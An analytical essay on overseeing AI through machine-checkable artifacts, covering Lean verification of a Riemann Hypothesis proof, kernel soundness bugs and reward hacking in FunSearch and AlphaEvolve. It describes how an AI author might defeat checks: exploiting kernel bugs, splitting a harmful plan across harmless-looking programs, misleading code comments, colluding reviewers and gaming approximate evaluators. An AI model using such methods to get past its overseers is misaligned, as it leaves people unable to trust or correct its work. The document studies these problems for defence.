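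How hard a result is to check depends on what its author has to supply. The creator of RSA-260, for example, only had to choose two large primes and multiply them, which takes a computer a moment. For someone given only the product, no known way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors is much easier than factoring it, so checking is far harder than generating. But if the creator also supplies the two primes, anyone can multiply them and run a fast test that each is prime.

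An artifact requirement uses this fact by letting an overseer send back any program that comes without a short proof that it stops, so the overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. This answers the halting example, but only for tasks where the author can find such a proof and the overseer can state what it should prove.

Defenders of delegation also point out that reviewing a research paper takes less work than writing one, and that testing a new graphics chip takes less work than designing it. Wentworth replies that these reviewers don't need to catch every error. Catching them all, including any that an intelligent author had deliberately hidden, would be much harder. In software security, for example, a careful programmer can stick to simple, safe methods, but someone checking unfamiliar code has to consider everything it might do.

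Defenders answer that people can get help with this too. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines one language model that writes a whole code base and another that points out possible bugs. It is easier for a person to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to find it unaided. The Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, offers some support for this. The tricks can take skill to invent, but people without much expertise can usually recognise them once someone points them out.

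This makes individual bugs easier to confirm, but it doesn't establish that no bugs remain, because the second model may have missed some or withheld them. Wentworth also argues that if there were flaws people couldn't recognise even after an explanation, nobody could list them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. The defenders' best response is to look for a trend. Researchers can measure how long experts take to confirm a flaw once it has been explained, and check whether that time grows, say from one hour to ten and then a hundred, as systems become more capable. They can do this in fields with an independent test, such as computer security, where anyone who doubts that a hole exists can watch someone exploit it.

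Checking an AI's work may take too long even when it is much easier than doing the work. If a design would take people 10,000 years of work to find and a hundredth of that to check, the overseers would still need a century. The slogan "verification is easier than generation" is only about relative difficulty, but overseers also need to be able to finish the check with the time and people they have.

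The argument's first premise claims only that *some* valuable tasks are easy to check, and Wentworth accepts this. He expects people to have little trouble delegating work whose important properties are easy to verify. He objects that the easily verified properties do not include everything people care about, or even everything they need to survive. Most of his case therefore bears on the fourth premise.

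### Outputs that decide the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, concerns the most important things people might want from an AGI. He uses the term *pivotal act* for an action decisive enough to prevent a later AI system from destroying the world. He claims that if an output could do this, people could not check it first and then use it safely.

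Yudkowsky argues that because people cannot yet perform a pivotal act themselves, any plan that succeeds must use something the AI system has worked out and people don't know. Because people lack that knowledge and only partly understand the real world, where the plan takes effect, they cannot work out everything it will do. In his view, a system whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that field. He compares the situation to giving a correct air conditioner design to someone in the thirteenth century. The person could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

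This last step is too strong as a general rule about checking, because people can verify one property of an object without understanding everything about it. For example, a computer can confirm that FunSearch's 512 vectors form a cap set even if nobody understands the set's structure. Tegmark and Omohundro would likewise say that nobody needs to foresee every consequence of a plan if the specification rules out a disaster and the proof is valid.

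But a proof about the world starts from a description of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are safe. Yudkowsky thinks that people don't know enough to do this where it matters most. In his example, someone could use a theory of gases to prove that an air conditioner cools a room, but a thirteenth-century reader could only test the theory by experiment, such as building the machine and feeling the air. That check works when a failure does little harm, but a pivotal act may not allow a trial run.

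Another reply is that no single output has to save the world. An AI system could produce many smaller artifacts, such as secure software or tools for inspecting other AI systems, and people could check each one. Barstad hopes for this kind of gradual progress. Even if Yudkowsky's claim is true, these artifacts could still be useful, though the requirement would achieve less. The sceptical character in Barstad's dialogue adds that another team may build an AGI and be less careful.

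### How much work can take this form

Proponents disagree about how much they can specify formally. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never invents bioweapons should state this as a formal requirement and run only versions that provably meet it. Von Hippel writes that formal oversight won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because it covers only what people can prove or disprove. He offers it as a solution to some safety problems and knows of no better solution to those.

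Miranda, who makes the broadest claim, sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships could not be described formally, and he explicitly includes love. He accepts Gödel's result that some true statements cannot be proved in a given formal system, but doubts that anyone can tell whether this limit matters for the real world.

Even if Miranda is right, the fourth premise doesn't follow. A rich enough language might let people express what they mean by a good life, but people would still have to write the definition and agree that it is right. A commenter on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* adds that a hostile AI system is a poor source of help with writing specifications. An overseer can check a proof without trusting its author, but has no comparable way to check advice about what to prove.

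This premise has the least support of the four. Its proponents' detailed examples come from mathematics and software, where people can already write many of the specifications. These examples justify extending the rule within those fields, but give little reason to think it covers most of what people want from advanced AI.

### An author that wants to pass

A sound check, by definition, accepts nothing that violates the specification, so the second premise is true as stated. In practice, people have to find out whether their checker is sound, and how much an undiscovered fault matters depends partly on the aims of the artifact's author.

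Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million faulty artifacts. If an honest author makes a mistake and submits one faulty artifact, the risk is one in a million. If a search submits $N$ faulty artifacts and the checker's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N.$$

If each artifact independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and still passing the checker, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent for a million artifacts, about as many samples as FunSearch drew. For ten million, it is more than 99.99 per cent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search keeps whatever passes. An agent that understands the checker could look for a fault directly and might need only one attempt. A low error rate on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a checker will withstand a capable author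 trying to get past it. A 300-line checker helps because people can examine all of it.

The premise about reading is more vulnerable, since the author's motives can affect readers even when they cannot affect the check. MIRI's essay points out that an intelligent system can choose its visible outputs to deceive people. It could write code that seems to do one thing but does another, with variable names and comments that support the wrong interpretation. Barstad suggests limiting what the system can express. For example, a system that looks for bugs could be allowed to highlight suspicious lines and supply inputs that trigger errors, but not to write explanations. An opponent he imagines objects that an example input can itself be text.

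Rewarding legibility has a similar problem. Barstad lists predicted comprehensibility to humans as one quality AI systems could compete on. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. By the same reasoning, a system rewarded when people feel they understand its code may learn to produce that feeling whether or not they do. Researchers would have to test what readers actually understand, for instance by asking them to predict what the program does on new inputs.

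Using a second AI system to review the first adds another set of motives. Yudkowsky imagines an AI designer whose plans contain hidden code for a new superintelligence. The AI reviewer approves the plans because it sees that this superintelligence would divide the universe between designer and reviewer. The example is extreme, but a reviewer may also simply miss the same faults as a designer trained in a similar way. A proof kernel cannot collude with the designer, because it only applies fixed rules to the file it receives. This is an advantage of proofs over AI judges, but it doesn't extend to any AI system that helps people choose the specification or read the code.

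### How far the comparison with program search holds

FunSearch shows that an evaluator can turn unreliable suggestions into reliable results, but some of the conditions it worked under would not hold for an agent that works for days, uses tools and can reason about its evaluator. The table lists the main differences.

| FunSearch | A capable, long-running agent | What the change weakens |
|---|---|---|
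| The model is fixed and its prompt omits the evaluator | It may learn from verdicts or study the evaluator | The premise that motives don't affect the check |
| Each output is a small change to earlier functions | It can plan across many outputs | The premise that readers catch what the check omits |
| For cap sets, the evaluator settles the whole question | Tests often cover only part of the purpose | The premise that enough work can take this form |
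| The best-known function fits on half a page | Its output may run to many thousands of lines | The premise that people can read the artifact |
| A sandbox blocks internet access | It may need networks and other tools | The assumption that it acts only through accepted artifacts |

FunSearch could have exploited an evaluator even though its model was fixed, because high-scoring functions went back into the prompt and could have moved the system as a whole towards a loophole. But the model had no way to work out where a loophole might be, since it saw only two functions at a time and had no record of the other attempts. An agent with a memory of past verdicts can form a theory of what the evaluator misses, and test it.

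People usually check artifacts one at a time, so they could miss a plan that spans several. An agent might submit a program that stores harmless-looking settings in a file, and weeks later submit another that runs whatever the file contains. Each program could meet its own specification, and a reader who sees only one might find nothing wrong. To catch this, overseers need a specification for the combined system, and someone has to read the programs together.

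Some of FunSearch's other conditions matter less for oversight. FunSearch needed a score that rewards partial progress, which ruled out theorem proving. This requirement limited its ability to find proofs, but AI systems have since produced long proofs, and checking them doesn't require such a score.

Formal proofs also share FunSearch's most useful feature, an evaluator that fully settles the stated question. Lean's kernel applies the same rules however capable the proof's author is. Most readers still can't follow very long proofs, so overseers checking them depend almost entirely on the theorem's statement and the software that checks the proof.

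## How a machine-checked proof is accepted from an untrusted author

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a Xena blog post of 12 November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is true because someone has checked it in Lean. He was thinking particularly of AI-generated code. Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude.

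| Question | What a "yes" rules out | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | A proof of some other theorem under a famous name | People who know both Lean and the subject |
| Does the code compile? | Missing files, errors and unfinished builds | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Altered definitions and extra assumptions | A program that compares the proof with a separate copy of the statement |
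| Is the proof valid? | A false proof that exploits a fault in Lean | Several kernels, preferably by different authors |

The Lean and Mathlib communities answer yes to all four questions for Alpöge's proof in their joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts have reviewed.

The procedure does not rely on the author's honesty. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose code is written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends the strictest checks for them.

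### Is the statement right?

A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the kernel checks only the proof. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, defining the statement that if $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n \geq 3$, then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because it defines the statement without proving it.

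Someone would soon notice this particular slip, since nobody could prove the result. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a bad translation of the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd: if $p$ is prime and $p = 4$, then $p$ is odd. No prime equals 4, so the translation applies to no number, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it.

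Something similar happened in February 2026 with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. A user of the Lean community's chat had presented a solution, and Paul Lezeau pointed out in reply that the formal statement was not Green's problem. It was a trivial upper bound already in the literature, apparently labelled "open" by mistake. The proof may have been correct, but the error was in how people had labelled the statement it proved. An overseer who keeps control of the specification can therefore still get it wrong.

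An author can also mislead readers deliberately. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean's notation also lets someone redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. If Mathlib doesn't already state a theorem, the guide asks for a Lean expert to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

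For the Riemann Hypothesis, Mathlib did already state it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log of the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the library's definition in full. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

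Here $\zeta$ is the zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$.

The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers $s$ at which the function equals 0. Some are easy to find, namely −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. The definition takes a zero $s$, excludes the easy ones, and requires the real part of $s$ to be 1/2. The easy zeros are written as $-2(n + 1)$ instead of $-2n$ because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which also causes the error in the Fermat example. The definition also excludes $s = 1$, where the zeta function has no finite value, because a function in Lean has to return something for every input.

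Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), while Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis takes up two lines of Lean code. This comparison makes the statement look shorter than it is, since those two lines depend on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function, the complex numbers and much else. Sutherland's files allow a fairer comparison. Alpöge's main file proves the Riemann Hypothesis and four other theorems, including the corresponding result for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The five statements take up 351 megabytes when exported with the library material they use, and the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, about 175 times as much.

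People could trust the statement without reading 351 megabytes because Mathlib's maintainers had checked the definition before Alpöge used it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test would likely reveal a hidden error in the formal definition.

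Other mathematical statements are harder to formalize. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

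He thinks the strongest evidence for that statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does provide some evidence, because if the list contained a garbled version of one group, the real group would be missing and a theorem saying that the list is complete would be false. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof would still be valid with a spurious extra entry, and nobody would notice the error.

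The Riemann Hypothesis is therefore an unusually easy case for an artifact requirement. Its statement was short and famous, and other people had already written and vetted it. Overseers who ask for a proof that new software is safe usually have to write the statement themselves.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running the author's commands and having Lean build the finished proofs, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the resulting 13 million lines. He put them in a sandbox, because unfamiliar code can in theory delete files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the project on it.

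That arrangement was reasonable between collaborators, but an overseer who doesn't trust an author shouldn't use the author's machine, because the machine is part of the trusted base.

A build can also finish without errors if it leaves out the file containing the main theorem, so the Lean community's guide lists this as something to check. The guide also calls for a complete project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and any libraries, because Lean changes quickly and code that compiles today may not compile next month.

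Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's proof without errors on the day of its release. Each module is a single file, averaging about 99 lines. He also compared the 8,700 compiled files of Mathlib and its dependencies with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out a doctored library, in which someone could have changed the definition behind a familiar name.

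By the next day, dozens of people had reported compiling the code, and all obtained the same raw proof file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that another rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes.

The repetition matters because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the proof author's employer, Anthropic, so a sceptic could question their independence. Sutherland published the proof files, their digital fingerprints and the commands for checking them, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without Claude.

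### Does the code prove that statement?

A project can contain the right statement and a valid proof that doesn't prove it. The proof may belong to a weaker theorem a few lines down, or the author may have changed a definition that the statement uses. Nobody can rule this out by reading 17 million lines.

A tool called Comparator can check a Lean proof from an untrusted author automatically. The reviewer writes a *challenge* file that contains only the theorem, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the proof. The author's work is the *solution*. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it.

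For Alpöge's proof, the community wrote a challenge that imports only Mathlib, so a reviewer can read the target without opening any of the author's files. Comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, a separate kernel, both confirmed that the proof matched the challenge. Sutherland's con-leche run covered all five theorems.

The list of permitted axioms prevents a simple form of cheating. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and users can add their own, including false ones. Someone could add the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom, "prove" it in one line, and the code would compile. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's five theorems it lists only Lean's three standard ones:

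- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is known to have one.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group related objects together and treat each group as a single object, related objects give the same result.

If the proof had left a gap with `sorry`, the list would have included a fourth entry, `sorryAx`.

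Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox around the author's code works, the user runs Comparator without administrator rights, and the operating system, hardware and kernel are sound.

It also compares Lean code only with other Lean code, so it can't establish whether a formal proof matches the paper that comes with it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, included both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen compared the two and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

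### Is the proof valid?

The last check is whether the kernel was right to accept the proof. During an ordinary build, the author's commands run in the same process as the kernel, and a malicious command could interfere with it. Reviewers therefore export the proof to a file that lists definitions, theorems and the logical steps that connect them. The file contains no program to run, and the joint statement calls it "inert". Other kernels can then check it without running the author's code.

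Alpöge's export contains 1,468,418 declarations, the individual definitions and theorems that a kernel checks. Sutherland's log gives the following results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | The full export | Still running |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The full export | Accepted, in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
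| con-leche, current version | The full export | Accepted, in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The full export | Declined to give a verdict |

The two older programs neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they do not support one kind of definition it uses. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

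The communities' statement a day later lists con-ron and the official kernel among the checkers that had gone through the export. Somebody had probably run a newer version of con-ron. The official kernel's inclusion is harder to explain, because two of its runs were still unfinished in Sutherland's log on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO. Other people may have completed their runs sooner. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the official kernel had already accepted every module and separately written kernels had accepted the whole export.

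Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something odd in the proof was "approximately zero", as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports. Xataka contrasts this with the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but after four years of work on it, twelve referees could say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales started a project to check the proof by machine in January 2003, which finished in August 2014.

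Official recognition of a proof can come later than confidence in it. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. According to the summary in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. That acceptance depends on people's judgement, and even Alpöge says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his proof.

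### Kernel bugs in the summer of 2026

Reviewers ran so many kernels partly because Lean's own kernel had failed several times that summer. A *soundness bug* is a fault that makes a kernel accept an invalid proof, usually a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. A contradiction implies everything, so a short proof of `False` gives an equally short proof of any theorem.

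The release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 22 July 2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such programs already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and people who used Comparator were safe.

The next bug was more serious. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described it in a postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested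 definitions, so it was not a real disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the repaired version, reports that this bug worked even against Comparator. The fault was in the kernel, so a bad proof could still pass after export. Nanoda did not have this fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

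This last result limits a common argument for using several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This is good protection against accidents. If two kernels each miss one honest mistake in ten thousand, and do so independently, both will miss only one in a hundred million. But someone who knows a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both, and it then doesn't help that the kernels were written separately. An extra kernel still helps, because the attacker needs another bug.

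De Moura's second postmortem, dated 24 August, describes a hunt for soundness bugs in the kernel. Another set of release notes in The Lean Language Reference lists several kernel fixes, including those for the two July bugs. Some of the bugs required malicious code alongside the kernel. Others survived export and could make Comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user added another checker, such as nanoda.

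AI systems helped find at least the two July bugs. This is a concern for using a kernel to oversee such systems, because a system that can find bugs for developers can also find them for its own use. Developers can use the same ability to search for bugs before they accept a proof. They have an advantage because each public fix makes attacks that rely on that bug useless from then on, but an author may know of a bug that the developers haven't found.

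### Kernels that come with a proof

De Moura describes the response in his 15 October post, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean has a new command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter setting, `--paranoid`, also runs four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damage to its memory. An ordinary version might silently return a wrong answer instead.

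Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean. The proof shows that, for any set of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts, set theory contains a matching structure in which all of them hold. `False` holds in no structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

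Such a guarantee removes a whole class of programming mistakes in the kernel, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory in the proof is itself consistent, which mathematicians generally believe but can't prove without assuming something at least as strong.
- The official kernel was right to accept con-leche's consistency proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in that kernel.
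- The compiler and runtime, the software that turns con-leche into a running program and supports it, work correctly. This includes Lean's routines for very large numbers.
- The computer works correctly.

Con-ron is meant to reduce the dependence on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. If both programs accept a proof, an error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to be the reason, because the Rust compiler and runtime would need to have the same error. However, relying on con-ron also means trusting Aeneas, and because con-ron copies con-leche's method, it can't independently check that method.

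Nanoda has no consistency proof, but it is useful because somebody else wrote it. De Moura expected Lean4lean's verification to be complete within a few months, but Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, so the two could share a design mistake. Running all the kernels protects against different faults, and for Alpöge's proof this took only modest computing time. However, de Moura warns that the present approach to external kernels does not scale to the libraries of more than a billion lines that some Lean users have proposed.

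### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Buzzard wrote his four questions partly to explain why accompanying Lean code isn't enough, even though most people would find it reassuring. In his post on Xena he stresses that for many of these papers nobody has yet worked through all four questions, although he has no reason to expect any of the checks to fail.

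Buzzard's figures for the release are slightly inconsistent. He says that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. He later gives the number of OpenAI theorems with Lean code as 290, or 40 per cent of 722, and says that for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The figures would agree if the 38 were additional to the 290, since 328 is 45 per cent of 722, but he describes them as part of the 290. He may also have counted theorems in one place and papers in the other. Either way, the code states the main result for roughly 250 to 290 of the papers, well under half.

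OpenAI never claimed more than this. It supplied the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were unfinished. But readers can easily miss the gap between what a paper claims and what its code proves. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls it impressive. OpenAI keeps that code in a folder of Comparator challenges, and a run could pass every check even though the conjecture had not been formally proved. theHigherGeometer (2026), commenting on Buzzard's post, believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture that links geometry and higher category theory, has the same problem.

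The errors found so far in OpenAI's release are all in papers without Lean code. By 12 November a sign error had led to retractions for three papers, and a kernel would catch that kind of error in a complete formal proof. This pattern is very weak evidence that formal checking helps. If about 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code and retractions were random, all three would fall in that group about one time in six. Buzzard mentions only one sign error, so the three retractions may in effect be one event.

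## How search learns to satisfy the evaluator instead of the purpose

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but the evaluator in a program search usually returns a number, and the search keeps programs that raise it. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. If the proxy differs from the purpose anywhere, some programs will score well without serving the purpose, and a search that tries enough candidates will probably find one. Evaluator gaming is better known as reward hacking, the term NIST, the United States standards agency, uses for models in training settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

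FunSearch's cap set evaluator leaves almost no gap between the score and the purpose. It counts the vectors in a set that the skeleton has already made valid, so a new function can raise the score only by producing a larger cap set or by tampering with the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's problems often involve integrals, distances between real numbers, or conditions that must hold at infinitely many points. Evaluators can usually only approximate these, and a search can exploit the errors.

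### A packing score that rewards overlaps

Suppose someone wants to fit 11 discs of diameter 1 into the shortest possible row. The answer is 11. Computers round most decimal numbers, so an evaluator that insists on a distance of at least 1 between neighbouring centres might reject a correct row over an error in the last digit. Its author therefore accepts any distance of at least 0.999999. There are ten gaps between the 11 centres, so the shortest row the evaluator accepts has length

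$$1 + 10 \times 0.999999 = 10.99999.$$

While the best row found so far is 11.2 long, the tolerance hardly matters, because the search can gain far more by closing real gaps. Once no gaps are left, the search can improve the score only by overlapping the discs. The tolerance is therefore a fault that does no harm when the search is weak but determines the result when it is strong.

A value of 10.99999 is obviously impossible, but in a research problem nobody may know the best value, and a real improvement can be just as small. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. An evaluator error in the sixth decimal place could have produced a false improvement of similar size.

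The disc evaluator is easy to repair. Its author can store the positions as fractions and test the distances exactly. Alternatively, someone can correct the finished row by moving the centres apart by a factor of 1/0.999999, which removes the overlaps and brings the length back to 11.

Some evaluators allow overlaps but penalize them. Suppose the score is the length of the row plus $w$ times the area that discs share, and lower is better. If two neighbours overlap by 0.01, the row gets 0.01 shorter, but the shared area is only about 0.00094. Even with $w = 10$, the penalty of 0.0094 is smaller than the gain. With $w = 100$, an overlap of 0.01 no longer improves the score, but one of 0.0001 still does. A larger weight shrinks the overlaps but never removes them. If the penalty is based on the depth of the overlap instead of its area, any weight above 1 removes the incentive.

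Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may ignore constraints written as penalties. It recommends giving the penalty a much larger weight and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. Neither would fix the disc evaluator, because small overlaps would still raise the score under a larger weight, and an instruction to the model doesn't change what the evaluator accepts. Georgiev and colleagues also penalized shared area in their packing experiments, but say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain overlaps.

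### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the problem setup. It appeared in the first problem they tried. They wanted a function $f$ for which the smallest value of

$$\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

is as large as possible compared with the square of the total area under $f$. Earlier work had proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked. Sooner or later it always proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. Numerical integration typically samples a function at a limited number of points, so its estimate can be far off if the function changes sharply between them. The authors say that if they tried the problem again,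 they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes.

Another loophole concerned graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined by an edge, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which every pair is joined. The problem asks how low the triangle density of a very large graph can be for each edge density. Razborov had already proved the answer, so the problem could serve as a test. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 lists of numbers, each describing a graph, but was not told what the lists were for. The evaluator plotted each graph's two densities as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve was to make as small as possible.

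The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's optimal curve, which is impossible for a correct solution. All the graphs were genuine, but the evaluator also counted every point on the straight lines between them as achievable. For example, a graph with edge density 1/2 can have no triangles, and one with edge density 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. The line between these two points passes through 0.133 at edge density 0.6, where the true minimum is about 0.142. The true curve bulges above the line there, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

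The repaired evaluator used the facts that deleting edges never creates triangles and that the minimum triangle density rises at most three times as fast as the edge density. From each point, it drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. In the example, the lines give a triangle density of 0.222 at edge density 0.6. This estimate is higher than the true minimum, but it can never be lower, and AlphaEvolve can improve it only by supplying a real graph with an edge density closer to 0.6. With the new score, the search converged to the correct curve.

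In a third experiment, the evaluation included a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that guess a hidden function. A program gained 1,000 units for a correct guess, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it questioned an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it completely. The early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes gave the formula away, for instance by replying that it was straightforward to decide whether "the function 1/(x+6)" was periodic. The best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they could get such a reply.

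The researchers limited the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes", which stopped the leak. But scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so they could afford only a very cheap model, which often answered incorrectly. The final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes a similar weakness in a system called ACES. One language model wrote programming puzzles meant to cover every combination of skills, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began to add comments listing advanced skills that the code didn't use, and the second model copied them into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Overseers who use one AI system to judge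 another's artifacts can likewise remove the author's explanations first.

### Repairing the score

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it is slower and sometimes narrows the search. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. For another, they wanted to arrange points and lines in the plane so that as many lines as possible pass through as many points as possible. A program using rounded numbers can't reliably check whether a line passes exactly through a point, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact but excluded arrangements that cannot exist on such a grid.

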